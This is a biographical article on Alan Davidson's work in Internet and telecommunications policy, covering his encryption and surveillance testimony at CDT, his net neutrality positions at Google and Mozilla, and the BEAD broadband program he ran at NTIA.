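# Alan Davidson's career in Internet and AI policy

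## Education and privacy advocacy, 1985–2005

Alan Davidson is an American computer scientist and lawyer who has worked on technology policy since 1995 for advocacy groups, companies and the US government. From January 2022 to January 2025 he ran the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA also manages the federal government's use of the radio spectrum and awards grants for broadband networks. Davidson now heads government affairs at Databricks, a data and AI company. He spent his first ten years in the field at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that promotes civil liberties online, where he worked on online privacy and related questions.

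The table lists Davidson's main posts. Those up to 2021 come from the *Senate Commerce Committee Nominee Questionnaire, 117th Congress*, which he filled in after his nomination to NTIA in October 2021.

| Years | Organization | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2005 | CDT | Associate Director |
| 2005–2012 | Google | Director of Public Policy, Americas |
| 2012–2014 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Visiting scholar and research affiliate, part-time |
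| 2014–2015 | New America, a Washington think tank | Vice president; director of its Open Technology Institute |
| 2015–2017 | US Department of Commerce | Director of Digital Economy |
| 2017–2018 | New America and the Mozilla Foundation | Fellow, part-time |
| 2018–2020 | Mozilla Corporation, maker of the Firefox browser | Vice President of Global Policy, Trust and Security |
| 2020–2021 | Mozilla Foundation | Senior Advisor, part-time |
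| 2022–2025 | NTIA | Administrator |
| Current | Databricks | Head of government affairs |

Davidson earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics with computer science from MIT in 1989 and a master's in technology and policy there in 1993. Between the two degrees, he consulted on information systems at Booz-Allen & Hamilton and, in the summer of 1991, interned at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions. In the summer of 1993 he was a policy assistant at the White House. His master's thesis, *Collective action and the development of technical standards in U.S. industry*, addressed a subject he returned to at CDT about a decade later.

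At Yale Law School he was symposium editor of the *Yale Law Journal* and founded a student association for law and technology. On one form he gave 2004 as the year of his law degree, nine years after he joined CDT. The résumé he attached to the form has no year for the degree.

At CDT he led projects on free expression, copyright, encryption and Internet governance, and also served as the group's chief financial officer. He testified at ten congressional hearings in those years. Three of them, all in 1999, were about encryption.

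### Encryption and the SAFE Act

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and its length is the usual rough measure of its strength, because each added bit doubles the number of possible keys that an attacker with no better method has to try. The Congressional Research Service worked through the arithmetic in *Encryption Technology* (2001). In January 1997, a 40-bit key was broken in three and a half hours. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long (two to the sixteenth power), or about 26 years on the same equipment.

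The Clinton administration wanted the police and the intelligence agencies to keep their ability to read suspects' messages, so it chose key recovery, in which a third party holds a spare copy of the decryption key and hands it over when an agency has the legal authority to ask. Many businesses liked the idea of spare keys for their own stored files in case they lost the originals, but they objected to the government deciding who could hold the spares.

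No US law limited the strength of encryption at home, so the administration used export controls. From December 1996, a company could easily export products with keys of up to 56 bits, or of any length if the product included key recovery. Most companies did not want to pay for both a strong version for Americans and a weaker one for export, so the export rule also affected what Americans could buy.

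Representatives Bob Goodlatte and Zoe Lofgren wanted to end this arrangement with the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which Goodlatte introduced in February 1999. The bill would have made it lawful to use and sell encryption of any strength and barred federal and state governments from requiring key recovery. Generally available products would have needed no export license after a single 15-day technical review. The bill would also have made it a crime to conceal a felony by encrypting incriminating material, with up to five years in prison for a first offense.

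Davidson testified for the bill on March 4, 1999, before a House Judiciary subcommittee. The subcommittee had held a very similar hearing two years earlier, and Davidson built his case by comparing what officials had said then with what had happened since. The transcript is in the House Judiciary Committee's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (2000).

In 1997 Robert Litt of the Justice Department had defended the 56-bit limit by citing a National Security Agency estimate that a $30 million supercomputer would take an average of about one year and 87 days to decrypt a single message by brute force. Davidson answered that in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a nonprofit, had sponsored a machine that cost less than $250,000 and broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. By those figures, the nonprofit's machine was nearly 200 times as fast, at less than a hundredth of the price.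 The comparison is a little unfair, because Litt gave an average and a single search can end early by luck. But in January 1999 enthusiasts combined the machine with a network of ordinary computers and broke another key in 22 hours. By then the government's standards institute was proposing to stop relying on the 56-bit standard for many uses.

Litt had also predicted that key recovery was "going to become the worldwide standard." Davidson told the subcommittee that, as far as CDT knew, no major key recovery product was widely used by consumers. Canada, Ireland and Finland had announced policies that let companies export strong encryption without key recovery. In 1997, eleven security experts had concluded that nobody yet knew how to build a recovery system on the scale the police wanted, and that its risks might be unacceptable even if it could be built. Davidson said that central access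 to the keys of millions of users would create new weak points in a network that was already hard to secure. He was also concerned that the administration had indicated that keys held by third parties would not get the Fourth Amendment's full protection against searches.

In his written testimony, Davidson acknowledged the loss to police as a "real, but narrowly focused, problem." Courts could still order companies to produce readable business records, and much stored data would remain available in the same way. The loss would be in interception, which must be kept secret from the target. He weighed that loss against the trail of purchases, messages and page visits that people were starting to leave online, which he believed had already given investigators a golden age of surveillance.

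Dorothy Denning, a professor of computer science at Georgetown University, opposed the bill on the same panel. She argued first that export controls were not what made American networks insecure. People were sending passwords and other sensitive data unencrypted, and she knew of no break-in, among the thousands reported to the national response center, that anyone could trace to weak exportable encryption. She also pointed out that a multinational company could already protect itself under the existing rules. She had just reviewed an American product, approved for export, that let a firm control and audit its own keys without an outside key holder.

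Denning's last argument was the hardest for Davidson to answer. She granted that determined adversaries could get strong encryption anywhere and that the controls drove some business overseas. But she argued that the controls had influenced the major product lines, and that many criminals and terrorists used those products "rather than going to the trouble of installing add-ons." On this view, imperfect controls could still be worth having, and the best course was to keep loosening them gradually.

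Both witnesses cited the same 1996 report by the National Research Council. Davidson quoted its conclusion that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, and Denning quoted its advice to relax export controls without abolishing them. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the report partly supports each of them. The council called key recovery unproven and told the government not to promote it aggressively, but it also wanted export controls relaxed gradually and kept in some form.

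Their remaining disagreement was largely about timing. Representative Howard Berman suggested to the panel that slowing a technology down may be the best anyone can do, as with missile parts. Davidson accepted that the policy might have slowed encryption, but said that at some point the drawbacks of doing so outweigh the benefits, "and I think we have gotten past that point." The answer to Berman depends a good deal on how many criminals used weak encryption only because it came with their computers, and neither Davidson nor Denning had a figure for that.

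The bill never became law. Five House committees approved it, but as Gregson reported in *Encryption Bill Headed to Full House*, some did so with amendments that would have replaced its text, and the resulting versions contradicted one another in places. In September 1999, however, the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any key length without key recovery, with some exceptions, and the Commerce Department issued the rules in January 2000. Davidson had been right that policy would have to move in this direction, but he had not expected the administration to make the change. "The Administration will not do it," he had written in March 1999, urging Congress to act. Pressure from Congress plausibly helped change the administration's mind, since the bill had more than 200 sponsors in the House. Davidson worked on encryption again in 2015, as a Commerce Department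 official.

### Carnivore and the pen register

At the 1999 hearing, Davidson had remarked that encryption keys were only one example of a larger problem. Companies were accumulating a great deal of readable data about individuals, and there was little law on who could obtain it. The FBI's Carnivore device provided a concrete example the following year. Agents installed it on an Internet service provider's network to pick out a suspect's communications. Davidson testified about Carnivore before another House Judiciary subcommittee on July 24, 2000, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (2000) published his statement.

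US law at the time gave investigators two main kinds of order for live surveillance. A wiretap order covered what people said. To get one, agents needed approval from a senior Justice Department official and had to show a judge probable cause and explain why ordinary methods would not work. A pen register order covered only whom a person contacted, which on a telephone meant the numbers dialed. The judge had to approve it if a prosecutor certified that the information was likely to be relevant to an ongoing investigation, even if the target was not a suspect. Investigators could reportedly use Carnivore under either kind of order.

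Davidson argued that the second kind does not carry over to the Internet, and he attached data captured on CDT's own network as proof. The Internet moves information in packets. Each packet has a header, with the numeric addresses that get it to its next stop, and a body, with the contents. In one of Davidson's examples, a computer at CDT searches the Barnes & Noble web site for a book. The header holds the addresses of the CDT computer and the bookseller's server. This is roughly what a pen register would record on a telephone line if somebody at CDT called the bookshop.

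The address of the page is on the first line of the packet's body. It includes the string "booksearch/results.asp?WRD=prostate+cancer", followed by a user identification code. An investigator who wants to know which page the person visited must therefore search the packet's contents, and Davidson doubted that a pen register order allowed this. The address also reveals what the person was reading about, because it can change with every search, unlike a bookshop's telephone number, which is the same whatever the caller asks for. A few weeks of such addresses would form what Davidson called a revealing dossier of someone's interests.

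Email raised the same difficulty. Another packet carried a message from Davidson thanking a member of the committee's staff for help finding a projector for the hearing. The packet's header showed only CDT's computer and its provider's mail server. The recipient's address was in the body, two lines above the subject and a few more above the text, so a device looking for the address would also scan the subject and text.

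Courts had held that callers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial. Davidson suggested that they might decide differently about web and email addresses, which reveal much more. In the meantime, he asked Congress to raise the standard for pen registers online and to require national reporting of their use, as it already did for wiretaps. He welcomed the higher standard the White House had just proposed, but thought it would not be enough if pen register orders reached full web addresses.

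The testimony's weakness was that Davidson did not know what the device recorded. "We have no idea if this is what Carnivore is doing," he said of the search through packet contents. He could show that it had access to all traffic on the link where it was installed, including that of people not under any order. He could also show how it might record the wrong person's traffic by mistake, since many providers reassign numeric addresses over time and a filter set to an old address may capture someone else's traffic. Outsiders could not check whether the FBI had guarded against this.

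So Davidson asked for open source review, in which the FBI would publish Carnivore's source code and design for independent experts to examine. They might find bugs the FBI had missed, and could establish whether the software kept within the terms of each order. Davidson answered the objection that publication would help criminals evade Carnivore by saying that a system so easy to evade could not be of much use. But review would not settle everything, because much depended on how agents configured the device once it was running. So he also wanted the service providers, who know their own networks and owe a duty to their customers, to carry out the orders themselves.

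Donald Kerr, the head of the FBI's laboratory division, answered for the FBI in a statement for the same hearing, *Internet and Data Interception Capabilities Developed by the FBI* (Kerr, 2000). He wrote that Carnivore gave agents a "surgical" ability to collect what a court order covered and ignore the rest. If an order allowed the interception of email but excluded online shopping, agents could configure the device to take only the email to and from the named person. Kerr explained that the FBI had built it because many providers could not separate one customer's messages from everyone else's, which is a fair reply to the proposal that providers do this work themselves. He also listed safeguards, including supervision by the Justice Department and the courts, the exclusion of improperly gathered evidence, and criminal penalties for misuse.

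Kerr did not address the request for the source code. He wrote that the FBI was sharing information about Carnivore with industry to help it develop standards for wiretaps, but this fell well short of publishing the code. He also did not discuss pen registers. The legal protections he described in detail all apply to wiretap orders, while Davidson's main complaint was about pen register orders, which lack those protections.

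### Technical standards as public policy

Carnivore was an attempt to add surveillance to an existing network. Engineers can also decide whether to allow for surveillance earlier, when they write the network's technical standards. In 1999 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that develops most of the Internet's core protocols, debated whether to build a wiretapping capability into them. It decided not to, judging that this would create unacceptable security risks. CDT and the American Civil Liberties Union contributed to the debate, but most of the participants were engineers.

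*Strangers in a Strange Land* (Davidson, Morris and Courtney 2002) treats the episode as one of several in which a technical body had in effect made public policy. John Morris directed a CDT project that had taken part in standards work since 2000, and Robert Courtney was a CDT analyst. The three argued that narrow design choices can have a more lasting effect on privacy, censorship and access than legislation, and that engineers make these choices in groups where few people represent the public. This had mattered less in the Internet's early days, when the network was small and the researchers who built it wanted openness and anonymity for their own reasons. Commercial participants with other interests had since arrived.

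Their clearest case concerns the numeric addresses of computers. Under the older system, IPv4, an address typically wasn't tied permanently to a particular machine or user. The IETF designed a successor, IPv6, partly because addresses were running short. In December 1998 it published a standard under which a computer on an ordinary office network would in many cases derive its IPv6 address from the serial number of its network card, which is unique and hard for users to change. As an unintended result, anyone who logged addresses could have recognized the same computer from one day to the next, even after it had disconnected and moved to another city. After a public controversy, the IETF published an optional alternative in January 2001 that did not use the card number.

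CDT had some success by joining such discussions early. In August 2001 it sent the IETF's leadership comments on a proposal to let machines in the middle of the network alter content on its way to the user. That November, the IETF's architecture board called for strong privacy and security protections in any such work. But Davidson and colleagues estimated that following one active working group properly took about a fifth of a staff member's time, and there were far more groups than advocates.

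Morris and Davidson wanted engineers to ask the policy questions themselves. In *Policy Impact Assessments* (2003), they proposed that standards bodies routinely assess the public policy effects of their work, with the IETF as the first example. They modeled the proposal on the IETF's existing rule that every standards document must include a section on security. In June 2003, in *Public Policy Considerations for Internet Design Decisions*, they offered the IETF a draft list of questions. These included whether a technology would attach a persistent identifier to a user or computer, whether it would create choke points through which a government could control what people see, and whether a third party could alter a message without the knowledge of the sender or recipient. Asking the first question in 1998 would have revealed the IPv6 problem before publication.

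Morris and Davidson knew the common IETF saying that "we don't do public policy," and they did not ask for long policy debates in the draft. They wrote that a standard with a harmful side effect might still be worth adopting, as long as the engineers had recognized the effect and considered whether they could reduce it.

Seven years later, *Facilitate, don't mandate* (Rabkin, Doty and Mulligan, 2010) found that the draft had drawn no public comments or citations before it expired. "Not many people paid much mind," Morris told the three Berkeley researchers. They thought a compulsory assessment would have been a mistake in any case. They looked at 20 IETF documents from 1996, well after the security section became mandatory, and found that only three had a substantive one. The sections improved once security had become a profession with its own experts and methods, a stage privacy had not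 yet reached. A company that found the process burdensome could also take its proposal to another standards body or publish it alone.

This is a strong objection to the mandate, but not to the questions. Rabkin and colleagues themselves called the list "an excellent start" for engineers without a background in privacy. Morris later wrote a successor draft with other co-authors, which also expired. The IETF eventually published RFC 6973, a document of considerations for protocol designers that covers only privacy. Marsan reported in the *IETF Journal* that a participant cited it when the organization debated whether its standards should take account of human rights.

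## The open Internet at Google, New America, the Commerce Department and Mozilla, 2005–2021

Davidson's concern at CDT that engineers might build choke points into the network was part of a wider case for an open Internet. One part of that case is opposition to censorship, the view that governments should not block or filter what people read and publish online. The other is net neutrality, the view that the companies that run the networks should not block, slow or favor lawful traffic on its way to their customers. The two can conflict, because opponents of censorship want governments to keep away from online content, while enforcing net neutrality usually requires a government agency to police the network operators. Davidson argued for both over the next sixteen years, but his position on net neutrality changed considerably.

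Davidson joined Google in 2005 as its first policy employee based in Washington, according to the MIT Alumni Association's *Keeping the Internet Open and Free*. He opened the company's policy office there and later ran policy for the Americas. By his own count, his team grew to more than 60 people.

### Google and censorship in China

In January 2006 Google launched a Chinese search site, Google.cn, and agreed to censor some of its results. Davidson explained this decision and its reversal at a hearing on March 24, 2010, transcribed in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Google and Internet Control in China* (2010). Google had judged that the benefit of giving people in China more information outweighed its discomfort with censoring, and it told users when it had removed results. In mid-December 2009 it detected an attack on its systems from within China. The attackers had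 also targeted at least twenty other large companies, and Google believed they wanted to get into Gmail accounts. It found separately that outsiders had been reading the accounts of dozens of campaigners for human rights in China. In January 2010 Google announced that it would stop censoring, and two days before the hearing it began redirecting users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong.

Davidson presented censorship as a trade problem as well as a human rights problem. More than 25 governments had blocked Google services in the previous few years. He argued that blocking a whole site over a handful of posts restricts trade far more than necessary, even if the government has a good reason to object to the posts. If the blocking also favors local companies, it violates the trade principle of non-discrimination. He wanted the United States to use trade agreements against such barriers, and perhaps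 to make Internet openness a condition of development aid. This argument gives governments a commercial reason to act, but it protects foreign companies better than it protects Chinese readers, because a government could satisfy the non-discrimination principle by censoring foreign and domestic sites equally.

At the end of the hearing, he recalled the 1990s saying that the Internet treats censorship as damage and routes around it. He told the commission that he was still an optimist, but that governments had spent the past fifteen years learning how to exert more control.

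### The Google–Verizon proposal

In the United States the main dispute was about network operators. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications networks, had adopted openness principles in 2005. In April 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had not shown it had the authority to enforce them against Comcast, a cable company that had interfered with its customers' use of the file-sharing program BitTorrent. The FCC tried to negotiate a solution privately with Internet providers and web companies, but called off the talks on August 5 after a public outcry, as Free Press' *FCC Calls Off Closed-Door Meetings Under Public Pressure* (2010) recounts. Four days later Google (2010) published a post in which Davidson and Tom Tauke, Verizon's head of public policy, set out a framework that the two companies wanted Congress to make law.

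Under Google and Verizon's *Verizon-Google Legislative Framework Proposal*, a provider of wired service could not stop its customers from sending and receiving lawful content, running lawful applications, or connecting legal devices that did not harm the network. It also could not discriminate against lawful content or services in a way that caused "meaningful harm to competition or to users." Prioritizing some traffic, including for payment, would count as a violation unless the provider could show otherwise. Providers would also have to disclose in plain language what their service could do and how they managed traffic.

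The exceptions were broad. Providers could engage in "reasonable network management," which covered congestion, security threats and anything else they did to manage "the daily operation" of the network. A provider that followed the rules could also sell "additional online services" that were distinguishable in scope and purpose from ordinary Internet access. Davidson and Tauke gave health monitoring and new gaming options as examples. These services could carry Internet content and give it priority. The FCC would report on them every year, and immediately if they threatened ordinary access or if providers were using them to evade the rules.

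Only the disclosure rule would apply to wireless networks, so a wireless company could have blocked a competitor's application as long as it told its customers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report on the wireless market every year.

The FCC could act on complaints, order a provider to stop, and impose a fine of up to $2 million for a knowing violation. It could not write general rules on blocking or discrimination, and it would have to give weight to the opinions of nongovernmental Internet bodies. It would have no authority over content or applications. The text gives the FCC exclusive authority to oversee broadband access and in the next sentence bars regulatory authorities from regulating it, so it is hard to tell how much power the FCC would have. A final clause would have opened the federal universal service fund to broadband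 in unserved areas. It also classed broadband as exclusively interstate, which would have left the states little room to write their own rules.

Critics objected most to the treatment of wireless. Michael Copps, one of the five FCC commissioners, said in MPR News' *FCC commissioner* (2010) that many people were already giving up their wired lines, so the companies were exempting what would become the main form of broadband. Free Press (2010), an advocacy group, predicted that wireless companies would block applications outright. Google had previously asked for similar safeguards on both wired and wireless networks, as Richard Whitt, one of its Washington lawyers, admitted in a reply to critics on August 12. He called the change a compromise. He wrote that customers had more wireless providers to choose from than wired ones, and that wireless operators need to manage traffic more actively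 because many users share limited capacity.

The point about capacity only partly supports Whitt's position. It is a reason to let wireless companies manage congestion, which the network management clause already allowed, but not to let them block lawful applications. Public Knowledge, another advocacy group, proposed the obvious alternative of applying the same rules to wired and wireless networks and letting the technology affect what counts as unreasonable.

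Copps also expected the additional services to create a "two-tiered Internet," with the best service going to affluent customers. Whitt had already answered a similar complaint from earlier critics, writing that these services could not replace ordinary access over time because they had to be distinguishable from it and the FCC would monitor them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) thought the requirement to be distinguishable set no real limit. It wanted companies to have to prove that a new service needed priority before selling it. EFF also judged any net neutrality proposal by whether it would clearly have stopped Comcast from interfering with BitTorrent. It could not be sure that this one would have, because the network management clause contained a catch-all.

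The critics disagreed about the FCC's powers. Copps said the proposal would make the agency a "totally toothless tiger." EFF, however, liked that the proposal limited the FCC to individual complaints, because it feared that an FCC with open-ended authority might police indecency online or protect large companies from new competitors. Public Knowledge objected to the limit because a startup might have to fight each provider in turn before the FCC, something established companies could afford much more easily.

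Whitt's best argument was that no agency could enforce any protection at the time, even against the worst discrimination, and that an imperfect law was better than none. Some of the criticism was exaggerated. The Technology Liberation Front's *Deconstructing the Google-Verizon Framework* (2010) compared the proposal with the rules the FCC had drafted the previous October and found very few significant differences. But the FCC could have tightened its own rules later, and the proposal would have removed that option.

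Congress never adopted the framework. In December 2010 the FCC issued its own rules, which were also less strict for wireless, and Verizon challenged them in court.

### Location data on Android

Davidson's last two appearances before Congress for Google were about privacy. In spring 2011 researchers revealed that iPhones stored up to a year of location data, and senators wanted to know why phones running Google's Android software stored it too, as the Associated Press reported in *Senate panel grills Apple, Google on location data* (2011). Davidson answered on May 10 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, in *Testimony of Alan Davidson, Director of Public Policy, Google Inc* (2011). He said Android's location service was off by default and sent Google nothing unless the user turned it on. He also said Google stored the data in aggregate with an anonymous token and deleted the token after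 about a week.

Google could less easily vouch for other companies' apps, because it had built Android to be open to developers and did not decide which apps could use a phone's location. Before installing an app, users saw what information it could access and could accept or cancel. Once installed, an app with Internet access could send the location elsewhere, and Google did not control what the developer did with it. Users therefore had to judge developers they might know very little about. Google still had considerable power over its app store, and NTIA criticized that power in a report during Davidson's time at the agency.

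Davidson told both hearings that Google supported a baseline privacy law covering data collected online and offline. On May 19, in testimony under the same title to a Senate Commerce subcommittee, he praised Senators John Kerry and John McCain for their work on such a law. He opposed separate laws for location data or for "Do Not Track," a proposal to let people opt out of ad targeting by all companies at once, because Congress would then have to revisit the subject with every new technology.

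Davidson wanted Congress to protect messages stored online as if people kept them at home, and to set a higher standard for police requests for a phone's location. He had made a similar request at CDT, for a higher standard for pen registers. He was less specific about what data companies could collect. He offered general considerations, such as weighing compliance costs against actual harm to users, and pointed to the industry's voluntary controls. He conceded that Google had made mistakes, citing the launch of its social network Google Buzz. Under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission that year, Google had agreed to an independent review of its privacy procedures every two years.

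### New America and the 2015 rules

Verizon won most of its case in January 2014, when a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's bans on blocking and discrimination. The FCC had classified broadband as an information service under Title I of the Communications Act, but the court found that the bans imposed duties the act allows only for telecommunications services, which fall under Title II. Title II lets the FCC regulate services much as it regulates telephone companies, while Title I gives it far less power. The FCC now had to choose between writing weaker rules and reclassifying broadband.

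Davidson became director of New America's Open Technology Institute (OTI) later that year, while the FCC was deciding. He was responsible for managing and raising money for a team of 40 technologists and policy advocates. OTI urged the FCC to reclassify broadband under Title II. Davidson co-wrote two op-eds during the debate, including one for the *Mercury News* in December 2014 headlined "Voters agree: A free and open Internet is crucial to our economic future."

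In February 2015 the FCC adopted the Open Internet Order, which moved broadband to Title II and banned blocking, slowing and paid priority on both wired and wireless networks. According to Arnold & Porter's *FCC Internet Deregulation Survives Court Challenge* (2019), the new classification potentially opened the way to regulating Internet providers like utilities. The order went well beyond the 2010 proposal, because the FCC could now write rules as well as hear complaints, and wireless companies had lost their exemption.

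### The Commerce Department

In May 2015 Davidson left for the Commerce Department to become its first Director of Digital Economy. Commerce took part in most of the government's debates about the Internet through its agencies for telecommunications, patents, technical standards and trade, but nobody spoke for all of them. The new post was meant to fix that. The secretary, Penny Pritzker, was also promoting Commerce as "America's Data Agency," Otto reported in *Commerce hires former Google director as digital economy chief*. Davidson advised Pritzker on the digital economy and led a team of senior officials working on it.

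In November he announced the department's Digital Economy Agenda, which had four aims: a free and open Internet worldwide, trust online through better security and privacy, broadband access for families and businesses, and innovation through intellectual property rules and support for new technologies. The FCC had just dealt with the network operators at home, and the first aim was largely about the flow of data and services across borders, and so about foreign governments.

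This agenda shared much with his 2010 testimony on China. In January 2016 he published an op-ed that presented the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among the United States and eleven other countries, as a way to preserve a free and open Internet. The agreement limited its members' power to stop data from crossing their borders or to make companies store it locally. These limits were roughly what he had asked for on Google's behalf, but China was not a party, and the United States withdrew in January 2017 before the agreement took effect.

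Davidson was much more guarded about encryption than he had been at CDT. At a conference in July 2015, a reporter asked him to choose between end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can unlock, and a weaker kind that the police could read when they needed to, but he declined. "We believe that encryption is an essential tool," he said, but he did not think this was "incompatible with public safety." The Intercept reported that he declined to speculate on how to reconcile the two, and called his answer the Obama administration's new mantra. The week before, the FBI director, James Comey, had suggested that Silicon Valley's engineers should work harder on a solution.

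In 1999 Davidson had sided with strong encryption without hesitation on much the same question, calling the loss to the police real but narrow. His 2015 statement that strong encryption and public safety are compatible is consistent with that view, but an official who wanted companies to preserve access for the police could have said the same thing. The statement was probably ambiguous because he was speaking for an administration that had not made up its mind. In October the administration decided that, for the time being, it would not seek a law requiring access.

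### Mozilla

When Davidson joined Mozilla in September 2018, the company was already suing the FCC. Under a new chairman, the commission had voted in December 2017 to put broadband back under Title I and repeal the 2015 rules. It had also barred states from adopting stricter rules. Dozens of other petitioners also challenged the repeal, including companies, state attorneys general and Davidson's former colleagues at the Open Technology Institute (OTI), according to the institute's *OTI Statement on Mozilla v. FCC Decision* (2019).

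The appeals court largely sided with the FCC on October 1, 2019. It accepted the return to Title I as a permissible reading of the law but threw out the ban on state rules, as Orrick's *D.C. Circuit upholds majority of FCC order overturning net neutrality rules* (2019) explains. The FCC had given up most of its own power to regulate broadband by moving it to Title I, and the court held that it could not then impose a blanket ban on state regulation. Davidson and his colleague Amy Keating called the result disappointing in Mozilla's *Breaking down this week's net neutrality court decision*, but welcomed the path it opened for the states. Mozilla decided in 2020 not to take the case to the Supreme Court.

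Mozilla's position differed from the 2010 proposal on almost every disputed point:

| | Google–Verizon proposal, 2010 | Rules Mozilla defended, 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless networks | Disclosure only | Same bans as wired networks |
| Paid priority | Presumed unlawful, but a provider could rebut this | Banned |
| FCC's role | Individual complaints, no rulemaking | Rules and enforcement under Title II |
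| State rules | Little or no room | Allowed |

Davidson's change of employer partly explains this. Google and Mozilla both relied on other companies' networks to reach their users, so both had a commercial interest in net neutrality. But Google also had a close business relationship with Verizon through Android. The legal situation had also changed. In 2010 the realistic alternative to a compromise might have been no rules, whereas by 2018 Mozilla could point to strong rules that had already been in force.

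The repeal does, however, make the 2010 proposal look somewhat better than it did at the time, because a new FCC majority could undo the 2015 rules by a vote but could not have undone an act of Congress. Davidson seems to have appreciated the value of a statute. In June 2019, after the House had passed a bill to write the 2015 protections into law, he published a post urging the Senate to "Save the Net," but the Senate did not pass the bill.

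Mozilla also campaigned against government access to people's browsing records. In May 2020 the Senate voted to renew several surveillance powers without an amendment by Senators Ron Wyden and Steve Daines that, according to Mozilla (2020), would have explicitly prohibited collecting web browsing history without a warrant. The amendment had failed by one vote, according to Sophos (2020), a security company. Mozilla and six other Internet companies, including Reddit and Twitter, then asked the House to add the protection. In Mozilla's *Protecting Search and Browsing Data from Warrantless Access*, Davidson argued that browsing and search data can reveal someone's private life in detail. He had made the same argument in his Carnivore testimony twenty years earlier. The renewal bill never became law, so Mozilla did not get the explicit ban it sought.

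Davidson moved to a part-time role at the Mozilla Foundation in 2020 and co-authored its report *Reimagine Open* in January 2021. In a Mozilla blog post, he and Alice Munyua asked whether the openness that had made the Internet successful also inevitably led to harms online. He had touched on a small example of this a decade earlier in his testimony on Android, where the freedom Google gave developers limited what it could promise users about their location data.

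## Broadband, spectrum and app stores at NTIA, 2022–2025

At New America and Mozilla, Davidson had argued about how Internet providers should treat their customers. At NTIA he took on the more basic problem that millions of American homes could not get a fast connection from any provider.

President Biden nominated him on October 28, 2021. At his Senate hearing on December 1, he named three priorities (*Testimony of Alan Davidson*, 2021). The first was closing the digital divide, the gap between people with and without affordable high-speed Internet service. The second was access to radio spectrum for both federal agencies and companies, and the third was a "better Internet," meaning one that was more secure, private and open.

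The job had become much bigger in November, when Congress gave NTIA about $48 billion for broadband in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. Most of it was for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for new networks through grants to the states. Senator Rick Scott asked in writing whether Davidson had ever managed a grant program of that size. "I have not," Davidson replied in *Questions for the Record*, and pointed to his two decades as an executive.

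Davidson had wide support. Communications Daily's *Post-Confirmation, Stakeholders Eye Davidson's Priorities* (2022) reported praise for his confirmation from AT&T, Comcast and Free Press, which had attacked his Google–Verizon proposal in 2010. Eight former heads of NTIA, who had served under presidents of both parties, asked for a quick vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Alan Davidson's NTIA Nomination Clears Commerce Committee, On to Senate Floor* (2021). The agency had lacked a confirmed leader since May 2019.

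The main doubt about Davidson was his limited experience with spectrum. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge acknowledged in Fierce Network's *Alan Davidson, an unknown in telecom, could become extremely influential* that Davidson lacked "a depth of background" in it, but thought he was up to the job. Some Republicans had other concerns. Senator John Thune worried that NTIA would attach net neutrality conditions to the grants or favor companies with union workers. Three senators asked Davidson in writing about net neutrality conditions, and he replied each time that he had not yet heard the views of NTIA's staff. The Senate confirmed him 60 to 31 on January 11, 2022, with 17 Republicans in favor.

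### How BEAD works

Congress made accurate maps a condition of sending states their BEAD money, S&P Global (2022) noted. Under the law, an address is unserved if it cannot get download speeds of 25 megabits per second and upload speeds of 3, and underserved if it can get those speeds but not 100 and 20. The FCC's older maps relied on reports by census block, so a company that served one house could make the whole block look served. Davidson agreed at his hearing that the maps were a mess, according to Light Reading's *Senators press Sohn, Davidson on how they'll implement broadband bill*. In November 2022, the FCC published the first version of a new map that covers individual addresses.

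NTIA then divided the money by a formula in the law. Each state started with $100 million, as did Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia, and four smaller territories split another $100 million. A tenth of the program, about $4.2 billion, depended on how many unserved addresses a state had in areas where building is unusually expensive. NTIA kept 2 percent for its own costs and divided the rest, roughly $32 billion, by each state's share of all the unserved addresses in the country. For a state, this comes to approximately:

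allocation = $100 million + (share of unserved high-cost addresses × $4.2 billion) + (share of all unserved addresses × $32 billion)

NTIA announced the results in June 2023. Virginia's allocation was about $1.48 billion. Excluding the $100 million minimum, Virginia received $1.38 billion, or about 3.8 percent of the money that depended on need.

Before it could spend its allocation, a state had to write an initial proposal explaining how it would choose providers, and NTIA had to approve it. The state then opened its list of eligible addresses to challenges. Local governments, nonprofits and Internet providers could submit evidence that the map was wrong, for example that a company advertised fast service at an address but would not install it. The state ruled on each challenge, and NTIA reviewed the outcome.

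Next, providers applied to serve groups of addresses, and the state had to provide for its unserved addresses before its underserved ones. A winning provider generally had to cover at least a quarter of the cost and finish within four years. It also had to deliver speeds of at least 100 megabits per second down and 20 up, and offer a low-cost plan to eligible customers. The state listed the winners in a final proposal. Once NTIA had approved that too, the state could sign contracts and construction could start.

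### Criticism of the program

BEAD had so many steps that it was bound to be slow. NTIA published the funding notice on May 13, 2022, ahead of its legal deadline, as Davidson told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Statement of Alan Davidson* (2022). It then had to wait another year for the map it needed to calculate the allocations. Axios (2024) reported that NTIA had approved 55 of the 56 initial proposals and made more than $28 billion available by October 2024. When Davidson left in January 2025, more than three years after the law passed, the program had not connected any homes.

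Senator Ted Cruz criticized "$42 billion to connect zero human beings" that March at the nomination hearing for Davidson's successor, Arielle Roth (Senate Commerce Committee, *Nomination of Arielle Roth*, 2026). He blamed requirements that NTIA had added on subjects such as climate resilience and prices. Other critics objected to NTIA's preference for fiber and its conditions on labor.

The preference for fiber is the hardest of these to reconcile with what Davidson had told the Senate. In his written answers he had supported an "all of the above" approach to technology. When Senator Roy Blunt asked him to commit to running the program in a technology-neutral way, he answered "Yes." Under the law, states were to favor networks that could easily be made faster over time, and in the 2022 notice NTIA interpreted this to mean fiber all the way to the building. A state could use other technologies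 where fiber would cost more than a limit the state set.

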